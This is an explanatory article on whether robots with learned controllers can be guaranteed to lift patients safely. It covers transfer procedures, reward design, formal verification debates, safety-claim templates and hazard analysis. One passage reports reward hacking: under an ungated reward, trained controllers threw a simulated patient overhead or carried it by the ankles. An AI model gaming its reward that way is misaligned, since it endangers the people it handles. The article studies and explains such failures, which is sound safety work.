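# Guaranteeing safe handling by AI-driven care robots: what the claim means and how to verify it

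## Patient handling and the robots built for it

Patient handling is the lifting, turning, repositioning or carrying of a person who cannot fully move alone. Nurses, care-home staff and relatives do it many times a day, mostly by hand or with a hoist. Since the mid-2000s, engineers have also built robots for the job, some with arms that reach under a person and carry them. More recently, a few groups have trained neural networks to produce the robot's movements instead of programming them by hand. Such a network is called a learned controller, or policy, and it learns to turn sensor readings into movement commands by trial and error or from demonstrations. Whether anyone can guarantee that a robot with a learned controller will not injure the person in its arms depends partly on what handling does to a body and partly on how the robot's sensor readings become motor commands.

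### From bed to wheelchair

A transfer moves a person from one surface to another, and bed to wheelchair is among the most common. The carer first judges how well the patient can use their legs. Under the guidance in StatPearls, a medical reference work, one carer may do the transfer alone if the patient can put weight on both legs and take small steps predictably. Otherwise, the transfer may need two carers or a mechanical lift. Florida Health Finder's *Moving a patient from bed to a wheelchair* sets a slightly lower requirement of one good leg.

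To move a patient who can stand from a bed to a wheelchair, the carer parks the wheelchair beside the bed at a slight angle, sets the brakes and moves the footrests out of the way. The carer rolls the patient towards the wheelchair side, puts one arm under the shoulders and the other behind the knees, and swings the feet off the bed, bringing the trunk upright. The carer then waits, because people often feel dizzy when they first sit up. Standing close, the carer grips a belt around the patient's waist, braces the patient's outer leg between their own knees, counts to three and rises while the patient pushes off the mattress. They turn together until the patient's legs touch the seat, and the carer bends at the knees to lower the patient into it. If the patient starts to fall, the carer lowers them to the nearest flat surface, which may be the floor, and a robot needs an equivalent procedure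 for falls.

A patient who can stand helps a good deal with the transfer by pushing, reaching for the armrest and saying when they feel dizzy. Someone who cannot stand can help much less, so carers usually move them with a hoist, a frame with a boom from which a fabric sling hangs. The procedure in *Patient Lifts*, a safety guide from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, consists mostly of checks. The sling has to be the right size, because a patient can slip out of one that is too large or fall out of one that is too small. The carers centre the sling under the spine, lay the leg straps flat and attach matching loops on each side. They raise the patient two inches and stop to check whether the straps hold, whether the weight hangs evenly, and whether the patient looks uncomfortable, even if they say nothing. If these checks pass, the carers lift the patient no higher than the transfer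 requires and guide them across by hand. Most hoists need at least two carers. The FDA advises against using a hoist if the patient is agitated, resistant or combative.

Lifting patients by hand injures carers mainly in the lower back. A carer who bends over a bed and reaches forward holds the load far from the spine. The back muscles act very close to the spine, so they must pull several times harder than the load to balance it, and the spinal discs bear the combined force. In *Characteristic values of the lumbar load of manual patient handling*, Jordan, Luttmann and colleagues (2011) measured this load using a bed, a chair and a floor that they had fitted with force sensors. They found high loads especially when an awkward posture was combined with a large force. Their "patient" was a second care worker who always helped at least a little, so a wholly passive person would presumably put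 more load on the carer's back.

*Occupational physical demands in eldercare workers* (Lögdal, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) collects modelled figures for nursing homes. Peak compression on the lower spine was about 5,090 newtons when one worker lifted a patient, 3,160 when two did, and 3,990 in a transfer from bed to wheelchair. The transfer figure comes from a different study with a different spinal model, so it is only loosely comparable with the others. *Comparing Draw Sheets*, a study of nurses pulling patients up in bed, gives recommended limits of 6,300 newtons for a single event and 3,400 (roughly the weight of 350 kg) for repeated ones. A transfer is therefore within the limit for a single event but exceeds the limit for repeated ones when carers do it throughout a shift. Japanese carers lift patients about 40 times a day on average, according to the technology outlet APPSO in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅*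 (2026).

Carers can also underestimate the strain. *Easing the Burden of Patient Transfers*, from the equipment maker Baxter, describes a study in which the company's ergonomics lab had 13 healthcare workers move a 140 lb (64 kg) patient from bed to chair. When the workers had only a belt to hold, most transfers exceeded the 35 lb (16 kg) lifting limit in US occupational health guidance for healthcare workers, yet they rated the effort as no more than "somewhat hard".

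Patients get hurt in other ways. The most obvious is a fall. NHS England (2019) describes a patient who fell from a sling while staff were hoisting without the help that procedure required. The patient broke both ankles and later died. StatPearls also lists kinked or disconnected tubes, swings in blood pressure and changes in mental state as adverse events, so a robot that never dropped a patient could still cause harm, for example by pulling out a drip.

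### The machines

Hoists run on wheels or ceiling tracks and are powered by a motor or a hand-pumped hydraulic cylinder. A mobile lifting robot does much the same job. The Danish company PTR Robots developed one with a university hospital and a nursing home. Unlike a ceiling hoist, it can shrink to pass through an ordinary doorway, and according to The Robot Report, staff can set it to bear more or less of a patient's weight during walking practice. Both hoists and lifting robots support the patient through a few known attachment points, and a carer stays beside the machine.

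Another design avoids lifting the person. Part of the bed separates and folds into a wheelchair with the person still on it, so nobody has to get an arm or a sling underneath them. Panasonic worked on robotic beds of this kind, and *Development of Transfer Assist Robot System Supporting Self-Reliant Life*, by Kume, Shimoda and colleagues, drew on that work. Transfer beds have since obtained safety certification. However, each device serves only one bed and one kind of transfer.

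Humanoids with arms are the most general machines, and their safety is the hardest to guarantee. The argument for them in *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) is that one mobile platform can use the same sensing and control for many care tasks, and could in principle accompany a person well beyond the bedside. The drawback is that a humanoid touches the patient with its hands, forearms and chest, at places that shift as the patient moves.

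The line of patient-handling robots began in Japan with RI-MAN, from the research institute RIKEN, and includes Waseda University's TWENDY-ONE. Miller and colleagues credit the Japanese humanoids of 2006 to 2015 with the first transfers of people from bed to chair. RIKEN claimed the first such transfer for RI-MAN's successor, RIBA, which could lift a person of up to 61 kg from a bed to a wheelchair and back, according to its *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009). RIKEN's *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011) describes the next version, which raised the limit to 80 kg and could pick someone up from bedding on the floor. ROBEAR could also help a patient to stand, according to RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015).

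RIBA's designers chose several postures in advance and the software interpolated between them, a method an engineer could follow on paper. Since a patient never lies in quite the same position twice, Mukai, Hirano and colleagues added touch sensors along the arms and used the readings to adjust the path. The project summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, gives sparing the patient's skin as one purpose of these adjustments, and describes using the same sensors to detect what the operator wanted. RIBA always had an operator, and *Development of a nursing care assistant robot RIBA* states that the caregiver monitors the surroundings and determines the suitable actions. Miller and colleagues note that, on the early humanoids generally, a carer also performed key steps such as lifting the legs, and made fine adjustments for the person's height. Much of the safety of these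 systems therefore came from a trained human standing next to them, and a system that removes the human has to provide that safety another way.

Two robots illustrate the state of patient handling in 2026. In August, a two-armed prototype from a Beijing company lifted a man from a mock care bed onto a nearby seat in front of residents at a retirement community. *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026), a report in the city's daily newspaper 北京日报, gives the robot's maximum load as 90 kg and quotes the founder as saying that all earlier tests took place in the laboratory, but it does not explain how the controller works. The other robot is AIREC, a wheeled humanoid at Waseda with 35 independently controlled movements. It has moved a 15 kg mannequin from bed to wheelchair by replaying motions that a learned controller had produced in simulation. Miller and colleagues trained that controller and describe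 how it works in enough detail for it to serve as the example in what follows.

### How a learned controller works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Miller and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated scenes at once, each with a robot, a bed, a wheelchair and a jointed human figure made of spheres and cylinders. An attempt ended early if the robot tipped too far or the figure fell. The simulated robot performed well after about an hour of training on one graphics card.

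Nobody tells the network how to hold a person. The engineers write only the reward, which in this case has the form

$$R = R_{\text{reach}} + \sigma R_{\text{path}} + R_{\text{task}}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d - d_0)/k}}$$

$R_{\text{reach}}$ grows as chosen points on the robot approach chosen points on the person, such as the left hand approaching the left shoulder. $R_{\text{path}}$ grows as the person's body follows a rough curve from bed to wheelchair. $R_{\text{task}}$ covers the final placement, the robot's return to its resting posture and a penalty for instability. The factor $\sigma$ scales the reward for progress along the curve according to $d$, the largest distance between the robot's hands or lower arms and the body points they should be holding. The constant $d_0$ is 30 cm, and $k$ sets how sharply $\sigma$ falls as $d$ increases. While the arms stay close, $\sigma$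 is near 1 and the robot receives the full reward for carrying the person along the curve. If the person leaves the arms, $\sigma$ drops towards 0 and further progress earns almost nothing.

Miller and colleagues also trained a version without the gate, whose transport reward measured only how far the person still was from the wheelchair. On the longer of two simulated routes, one training run produced a robot that carried the figure upside-down by the ankles, and two others produced robots that threw it overhead. The training algorithm was working correctly, since throwing the figure does bring it closer to the wheelchair. The improved reward fixes this, but it still has no term for the force on the person's skin, ribs or joints. It accounts for comfort only through the designers' choice of where the robot should hold the person.

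After training, the network is one link in a chain. Thirty times a second it takes in a list of numbers: the robot's joint positions, speeds and torques, its centre of mass, and the positions of five points on the person's shoulders, thighs and waist. It outputs 35 numbers, one small change of position for each controlled movement. Ordinary software caps and smooths these changes and passes the resulting target positions to a low-level motor controller, which in the simulation follows a simple law:

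$$\tau = K_p(\theta_{\text{cmd}} - \theta) - K_d\,\dot\theta$$

The torque $\tau$ at a joint is a term proportional to the gap between the commanded angle $\theta_{\text{cmd}}$ and the actual angle $\theta$, minus a damping term that grows with the joint's speed. The network therefore controls force only indirectly, by commanding a position. If a patient's body is in the way, the gap remains and the motor keeps pushing, up to the torque limit the engineers have set.

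The other main route is imitation learning, in which a person demonstrates the task, either with their own body or by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to reproduce it. When Miller and colleagues had an expert steer the robot remotely, the expert could not lift the mannequin reliably because it slipped too quickly for them to respond. Miller and colleagues also object that imitation produces a fixed trajectory that cannot adjust when a patient moves. That seems too harsh as a general claim, because a network trained on varied demonstrations still uses sensor readings at every step, and they themselves regard the methods as complementary.

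RIBA is easier to inspect than either kind. When a programmed controller does something odd, an engineer can look for the posture or threshold responsible, change it, and say what else the change affects. AIREC's network has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, which makes more than 168,000 adjustable numbers, not counting those that connect the inputs. No single number corresponds to a rule such as "support the head", so an inspector learns almost nothing from reading them. Miller and colleagues concede that a typical network comes with "no certificate that small shifts in state will not produce unsafe actions". But readable rules are only as good as their fit to the patient. Methods that calculate contact forces from an explicit model can offer safety guarantees, but they need an accurate model of a person who may cough, stiffen or grab the bed rail.

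### A resident, a bed and a robot

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which people often use interchangeably. A hazard is anything that could cause injury, such as an unlocked wheelchair or a forearm across a frail ribcage. Harm is the injury itself. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so a rare fracture and a frequent bruise can both matter.

A controller trained in simulation can behave differently on the physical robot, a hazard known as the sim-to-real gap. AIREC's simulated wheelchair was at first fixed in place, and the network learned to push hard against it while lowering the person. A real wheelchair would have tipped over. The team enlarged the invisible collision boundary around the simulated chair so that the robot learned to keep clear of it.

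The example used throughout is a care-home resident who weighs 50 kg and cannot stand on either leg. She is lying in a height-adjustable hospital bed with a wheelchair beside it. A two-armed robot with a learned controller has to slide its arms beneath her, lift her, turn, and lower her into the wheelchair. Today two carers would probably move her with a hoist.

The robot in the example is AIREC with stronger motors, because the real one has a payload limit of about 35 kg and could not lift her. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre from the body, together with the robot's own 25 kg arm, takes about 375 newton-metres at each shoulder, which is rated for 220. That calculation appears to put her whole weight on one shoulder. If both arms shared it equally, each shoulder would need about 250, still above the rating. Suitable motors exist, but they make the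 safety problem harder, because a shoulder that can hold 50 kg at half a metre can also press on her chest with about 500 newtons.

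## What a safety guarantee can claim

A robot strong enough to lift a resident is also strong enough to injure her, so any guarantee has to be a promise about how the robot will behave or what happens if it fails. People use the word "guarantee" for at least five such promises. A care home choosing a robot needs to know which one the maker is offering, what would make it false and who could check.

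| Promise | Example | What would make it false | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute safety | "This robot cannot injure a patient." | A single injury | Nobody in advance, because the promise covers every future transfer |
| Proof conditional on a model | "In every case the model allows, the robot keeps hold of the patient." | A case within the model where the robot lets go. If the model itself is wrong, the proof stays valid but does not cover the real transfer | Anyone with proof-checking software can check the logic. Checking the model takes access to the robot and data on patients |
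| Bound on the probability of failure | "The robot drops a patient in at most 1 in 100,000 transfers." | A true failure rate above the bound, which a single drop does not establish | A statistician with complete test and incident records |
| Conformity with a standard | "The robot meets the safety standard for its type." | Any requirement in the standard that the robot fails | A test laboratory or certification body |
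| Legal promise to compensate | "We will pay if the robot injures a patient." | A valid claim that the company does not pay | A court, after the injury |

Neither conformity to a standard nor a promise of compensation proves that a robot is safe. A robot can meet every requirement of a standard and still drop someone in a way its writers did not foresee. A company can promise compensation for a dangerous robot if paying claims costs less than redesigning it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats liability and redress as one gap in regulation and independent verification of safety claims as another.

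Proofs have a different weakness, which is that they don't show whether the specification is right. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification and the system meet people's needs. A proof is a form of verification. If the engineers set a force limit too high for a woman with osteoporosis, the robot can break her rib even though the proof is correct.

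### Why "safe" does not mean "harmless"

Safety engineers call a machine safe when its risk is low enough for people to accept. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees follow when they write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk ("risk which is not tolerable" in the 2014 edition). If safety required zero risk, no hoist could count as safe, because patients occasionally fall from hoists, as in the fatal case that NHS England described.

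The Guide also recommends the term "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong. It bases the tolerable level of risk on society's current values. So although a maker can measure how often its robot drops people, it cannot decide alone what rate is acceptable.

### World model, specification and verifier

A framework called guaranteed safe AI tries to make the conditional proof strong enough to rely on. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

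- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The framework does not require the AI system itself to be readable, which suits a network like AIREC's.

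For the transfer, the world model has to describe the robot: the masses of its arms, the torque limits of its motors and the delay between a sensor reading and a movement. It also has to describe the room, including the height of the bed and how easily the wheelchair tips. The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for their household robot example covers home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot. It doesn't include the human body, although the specification requires that no harm comes to people. Their medical diagnosis example does include a model of the body, and a robot that carries people needs one too, alongside the models of the robot and the home.

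A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the controller commands the robot's forearm to a position slightly inside the space that the resident's body occupies. The arm cannot get there, so it presses on her. In the simplest model, the arm and her tissue behave like two springs pushed together, and the force is

$$F = \frac{k_r k_h}{k_r + k_h}\,\delta$$

where $k_r$ is the stiffness of the arm, $k_h$ is the stiffness of her tissue and $\delta$ is the overlap between the commanded position and her body. Take an overlap of 2 cm and an arm stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. If the forearm meets soft tissue with a stiffness of 2,000, the force is about 33 newtons. If it meets ribs with a stiffness of 20,000, the force is about 133. The stiffnesses are only illustrative, but the command is identical in both cases and the force differs fourfold. A model of the robot alone cannot predict which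 force she will feel.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) give the full version of this calculation, with moving bodies and pressure spread over the area of contact, in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. They also conclude that the severity of an injury depends on the robot and the human together.

The body model also has to cover what the resident might do. Nobody can predict when she will cough or grab the bed rail, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours and requiring it to check every one. For example, the model might allow her to push in any direction, at any moment, with any force up to 100 newtons.

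The specification turns "do not hurt her" into quantities that the model contains. For contact force, Pagliarani and colleagues define a margin

$$\rho(t) = 1 - \frac{F(t)}{F_{\max}}$$

where $F(t)$ is the contact force at time $t$ and $F_{\max}$ is the limit for that person and context. The margin is positive while the force is within the limit and negative when the force exceeds it. The specification for the transfer could require a positive margin throughout, plus a condition that her trunk stays supported until it rests on the bed or the seat. A robot that refuses to move would satisfy both, so the engineers also have to require it either to complete the transfer or to return her to bed.

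The verifier then has to show that the controller meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for humans to read and check. A standard set of tests is level 2, and tests with randomly varied conditions are level 3. A strong guarantee needs level 8 or above, so even a long series of successful transfers with a mannequin falls well short of one.

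A safety guarantee can say more than yes or no. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) distinguishes a proof that an event never happens in the model from a proof that its probability stays below a stated number. A weaker kind of guarantee shows only that an estimate would converge on a correct bound if the computation ran long enough.

All of these guarantees are relative to the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for what happens when the model might be wrong. If the probability of an error in the model is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

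$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

AIREC's controller issues 30 commands a second, so a one-minute transfer has 1,800 steps. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the probability that the proof covers the whole transfer is at least 0.9982, so up to about one transfer in 556 could fall outside it. In a care home with 20 residents who each need four transfers a day, that is up to about one transfer a week. Most transfers outside the proof might still end well, but the proof would not guarantee it. The value of $\varepsilon$ has to come from observing real robots and real patients, because no proof can supply it.

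### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that the only way to guarantee control of very capable AI systems is to build them so that they provably meet human requirements, and that AI itself will soon make this feasible. In a talk the same year, Tegmark said that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, which is a much higher standard than persuading a judge.

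Dickson (2024) disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. For example, engineers on the Perseverance mission to Mars used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. Their proof did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about four fifths of the risk in place. Dickson adds that companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars but have no proof that the cars will not crash.

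Dickson also doubts that anyone can model a human body well enough. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and the body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about biological models in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. But Dickson's example was the effect of an unknown virus, and a commenter on the essay objected that the defenders had proposed much narrower checks. The commenter's objection also applies to a transfer, where drops are a better subject for proof than fractures. Predicting whether a 50 kg body will slide off a forearm takes its mass, shape and friction, not a simulation of its cells. Predicting whether a given force will break this woman's rib is harder, because it depends on the condition of her bones, which no one measures at the bedside.

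Omohundro, replying to Dickson, argued that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems that are easy to verify. This works for the robot, whose maker can choose simple motors with known limits, but not for the resident's body, which engineers do not design. Omohundro also pointed out that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter answered that engineers mostly work from measurements and overbuild to cover the effects they cannot model. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree with the sceptics, acknowledging that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. The strength of an elderly woman's ribs also has to be learned from data.

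Ammann's better reply is that a model can be inexact and still be true. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the real value is 20 or 45. If engineers choose bounds wide enough to include everything that can happen, a proof about the model also applies to the real world. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation. One commenter asked how anyone could produce one for human psychology. This is less of a problem for a transfer than it might seem, because the model needs a limit on how hard the resident can push, not an explanation of why she pushes.

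Wide bounds can make the proof useless. Suppose the resident lies across the robot's forearms and they tilt. If we ignore the way the arms cradle her, she starts to slide when the tangent of the tilt angle exceeds the coefficient of friction between her clothes and the arms. If the model allows any coefficient, including zero, every tilt is dangerous and the verifier rejects every lift. If the engineers assume a coefficient of at least 0.3, the arms can tilt by almost 17 degrees. But if a carer leaves a slippery sheet under her with a coefficient of 0.1, she slides at 6 degrees. The engineers have to pick a bound that is narrow enough to permit a lift and wide enough to be true, and they can only find out whether one exists by measuring. A critic of Ammann's post thinks that useful over-approximations are not feasible at all. That seems too pessimistic for friction, because a care home can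 control what its residents wear and lie on, but it may be right for muscle spasms.

Ammann's example of modelling soft contact is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The hardest thing to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound. A table-tennis robot loses a point when the approximation is poor, but a care robot could injure someone.

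Ammann's remedy is a monitor that compares what the robot senses with what the model predicts and switches to a more cautious controller when they diverge. The guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether the condition still holds, so the same critic is wrong to object that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. However, the switch has to happen while there is still time to act, and a robot holding a person in mid-air cannot simply turn off.

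### "This robot never drops a patient"

The sceptics are right to reject this claim if it is taken literally, because a gear can break, a carer can forget to lock the wheelchair's brakes, and no model lists every such event. The word "drop" also needs a definition, since a trained carer deliberately lowers a falling patient to the floor.

The defenders could offer a narrower guarantee. If the resident weighs between 45 and 55 kg, the friction is at least 0.3, she pushes with no more than 100 newtons and every motor delivers its rated torque, then her trunk stays supported until it reaches the bed or the seat. A proof of this would be worth having because it would rule out the behaviour of the early AIREC controllers that threw the simulated figure overhead, in every case the model allows, including cases too rare for testers to come across. But her trunk could lose support if an assumption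 fails, so someone still has to count how often the assumptions fail.

Some defenders accept this. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied to Dickson that the approach does not rely on a failure rate of 0% and that the specification can include probabilities of harm. Even Tegmark compared the rule he wanted for advanced AI to the one for medicines, which companies may not sell without quantitative safety bounds. Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects, so that standard is much weaker than a guarantee that physics makes harm impossible.

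The defenders have a stronger case when they compare proofs with testing alone. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's test record no longer predicts its safety if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around it. Carers might likewise stand further from the robot once they trust it. A proof that assumes a carer within reach would then stop applying too, but the assumption is written down, so someone can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers still calculate a bridge's strength before building it, even though bridges occasionally collapse.

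Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) suggested a much smaller test in *Provably Safe AI*, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A commenter offered to bet up to $10,000, to be settled by the end of 2026, that nobody would try to make such a lock or that the attempt would fail. A lock has a few metal parts, and its designer chooses all of them. If a proof for a lock is in doubt, a complete proof that a robot will lift a frail person safely is even further away.

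### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author on the 2024 framework, and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan included using AI with quantitative safety guarantees in real physical systems, and that work might eventually have helped with care robots.

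The plan has since changed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA would stop funding specialised ones and build a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance. According to its programme page, ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. In the revised programme thesis, the new director, Nora Ammann (2026), still hopes to reach physical systems later, but mentions "robotics in human environments" only in a list of possible applications.

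The tools could still make proofs about robots easier to produce. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will have to audit carefully. For a transfer, those are the force limits and the model of the resident's body. Ammann also accepts Dickson's 2024 point that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. A proof about a robot's design does not cover a particular robot with worn gears or later software.

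### A template for a safety claim

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a safety claim specify the intended users, the task, the environment, the permitted kinds of contact and any assumptions about training or protective equipment. If the claim is also to include a number, it needs a defined harm, a maximum rate and a level of confidence. Put together, this gives:

> For [patients], when the robot performs [task] under [conditions], [harm] will occur at a rate of no more than [maximum rate]. The evidence supports this with [confidence], provided that [assumptions].

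For the resident, the entries might look like this. The numbers are examples, and no existing robot has met them.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults of 45 to 55 kg who cannot stand, with no recent fracture and no severe spasms |
| Task | One transfer from bed to wheelchair, with contact only at the shoulders, back and thighs |
| Conditions | A named model of bed and wheelchair, dry clothing, a clear floor and a trained carer within reach |
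| Harm | The patient's trunk or pelvis leaves the robot's support and falls onto any surface |
| Maximum rate | 1 in 100,000 transfers |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Assumptions | The wheelchair's brakes are on, the motors deliver their rated torque, and the software is the version that the maker tested |

In the care home with 80 transfers a day, the maximum rate would allow about one drop every three and a half years. People can debate whether that is acceptable and compare it with the record of hoists, which they could not do with a claim of "never". Bruises, fractures and pulled-out tubes each need a separate claim, because a rate that might be tolerable for a bruise would be far too high for a fall.

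The assumptions need the most care, since a manufacturer can make almost any robot look safe by adding enough of them. Each one should come with a way to check it before the lift begins, such as a sensor on the wheelchair's brakes or a software version that the carer can read on a screen. If nobody can check an assumption in time, it should not be on the list. For example, the guarantee should not assume that a resident won't have a spasm, because even a resident with no history of spasms may have her first one during the lift. If she falls as a result, that fall has to count towards the failure rate.

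## Choosing the patients, transfers and hazards the claim covers

The operating envelope of such a claim is the set of patients, tasks and conditions, including rooms and equipment, for which the maker promises safe handling. A wide envelope is hard to support with evidence, but if the envelope is narrow, carers must still lift every patient outside it.

Bed to wheelchair is a sensible transfer to start with. *Caregiving activities causing occupational low back pain in Japanese social welfare facilities and hospitals* lists 1,086 cases of back pain that carers in welfare facilities developed while transferring someone. A third came from transfers from bed to wheelchair and another quarter from transfers back to bed. Carers make these two transfers often, so the figures do not show that either is unusually risky each time, but a robot that did only these would still spare carers a lot of strain.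 The transfer back to bed needs its own claim because the robot has to get its arms behind someone who is leaning on a backrest.

### Whom the claim leaves out

New Zealand's accident insurer, ACC, groups handling risk factors into workplace organisation, physical environment and client characteristics. The table applies these to the resident, with example limits.

| Factor | Limit in the example | Who loses out | Check before the lift |
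|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and size | 45 to 55 kg, with a build like those in the simulator | Heavier people, who strain carers most, and very thin people | A recent weighing |
| Bearing weight | Cannot stand on either leg | People who can half stand and may push off unexpectedly | The carer's assessment that day |
| Spasms | No severe spasms on record | Many people with spinal cord injuries | Care record |
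| Skin | No sores or tears where the arms touch | Many of the oldest and most malnourished residents | The carer looks |
| Surgery and fractures | None recent | People just back from hospital, when they need the most help | Care record |
| Lines and catheters | At most a urinary catheter, with the bag fixed to her clothing | Most acutely ill patients | The carer traces each tube by hand |
| Dementia and consent | She can agree, and can ask the robot to stop | A large share of care-home residents | The carer asks her just before the lift |
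| Furniture | One model of bed and one of wheelchair | People with custom seating, who are often the most disabled | A code on each frame |
| Floor | Level, dry and clear | People at home with rugs and thresholds | The carer looks |
| Staff | One trained carer within reach | People who live alone, and short-staffed night shifts | A button that the carer holds down |

Suppose five of these limits each exclude a fifth of residents. If the limits were unrelated, only about a third of residents would remain inside the envelope. In practice more remain, because the limits overlap: someone with a newly repaired hip may well also have thin skin and dementia. But the excluded residents are the frailest, who depend most on being lifted.

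Patients excluded from the claim still face risks when they are moved. If the alternative for a resident with spasms is two carers and a hoist, excluding her improves the robot's failure rate without making her any safer. For each exclusion, the maker should say how carers will move that person instead and how risky that is. A hoist won't always be suitable, since the FDA advises against using one on an agitated patient.

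Consent is the hardest limit to set. A resident with dementia may agree to the transfer and then panic when the robot's arms close around her. A relative may have the legal authority to agree on her behalf, but that will not calm her. The maker could exclude from the claim everyone who cannot reliably say "stop", or include them and rely on the carer to notice distress. Including them helps many more people, but the claim then assumes that the carer is paying attention.

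### How engineers search for hazards

Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, analysed a two-armed robot that helps people put on jackets, surgical gowns and shoes. They drew the task as a 20-step flowchart, then applied a method called SHARD, asking of each step what would happen if the robot left it out (omission), did it when nobody wanted it (commission), did it early or late, or did it with the wrong quantity, such as too much force (value). For each answer they recorded causes, a severity and a possible design change.

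SHARD covered the user's possible actions only superficially, so the study also used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This method starts from the actions that people and machines take and identifies when each would be unsafe, even if every part is working. The two methods identified 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors. The more serious user hazards included losing their balance, getting tangled in the garment, blocking the robot's path and moving suddenly or changing their mind. The severity scale ran from annoyance, through discomfort and bruising, to strains and sprains. An analysis of a transfer would have to extend the scale to fractures and death.

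A different researcher then looked for gaps in the results, and the team concluded that these methods can miss problems with the timing of joint actions, the behaviour of relatives and pets, and effects that build up over months. They suggested adding a guide word such as "periodically", which might prompt an analyst to notice that too much help can make a person dependent.

A robot for breast X-rays comes closer to a transfer, because it has to hold a person in position. Radiographers cannot support a patient during the exposure without receiving radiation themselves. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, applied the hazard analysis methods SHARD and STPA to a two-armed prototype designed to give this support. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing or misunderstanding and could occur even with every component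 working. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient has settled, or the patient might move before the robot's arms have returned to rest. They required the robot to stay still until it has confirmed the patient's posture and readiness, to wait after each change of position, and to repeat its checks after any interruption.

Both analyses depend on how well the flowchart matches what people do. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a later dressing robot whose designers started with a hazard analysis of simplified scenarios, then watched people dress each other and revised the requirements. Engineers building a transfer robot could do the same by watching experienced carers. According to the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*, the CHIRON project, which built a ceiling-mounted robot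 to assist frail older people, ran workshops with care providers and combined the results with an Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis. As its name suggests, that method covers the robot's surroundings, which can include relatives and pets.

### The resident's transfer, stage by stage

AIREC's network sends one continuous stream of commands from the first reach to the final withdrawal, so the engineers have to divide the transfer into stages themselves. At each boundary between stages, separate software can hold the robot back until a condition is met.

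During the approach, the robot's forearms slide between the resident and the mattress. If an arm drags her skin sideways while her weight holds the tissue underneath in place, the shear can tear the skin. The network tracks five points on her body, none of them on her head, hands or feet, and it does not detect her catheter. The robot could trap her fingers against the bed rail or hook a tube, and register at most a little extra torque at a joint. If it starts before she has agreed, she may be frightened and grab the rail. Stefanakos and colleagues point out that their patients would meet the robot only once every three years. A care-home resident would meet hers several times a day and might get used to it, but someone with severe memory loss may not remember it from one day to the next.

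When the robot grasps the patient, the main danger is a wrong value for the position of its arms or the area of contact. If the arm under her thighs is too close to her knees, her hips hang unsupported between the two arms, and she can fold in the middle and slip through. If the contact area is too small, her weight is concentrated on a narrow strip of skin.

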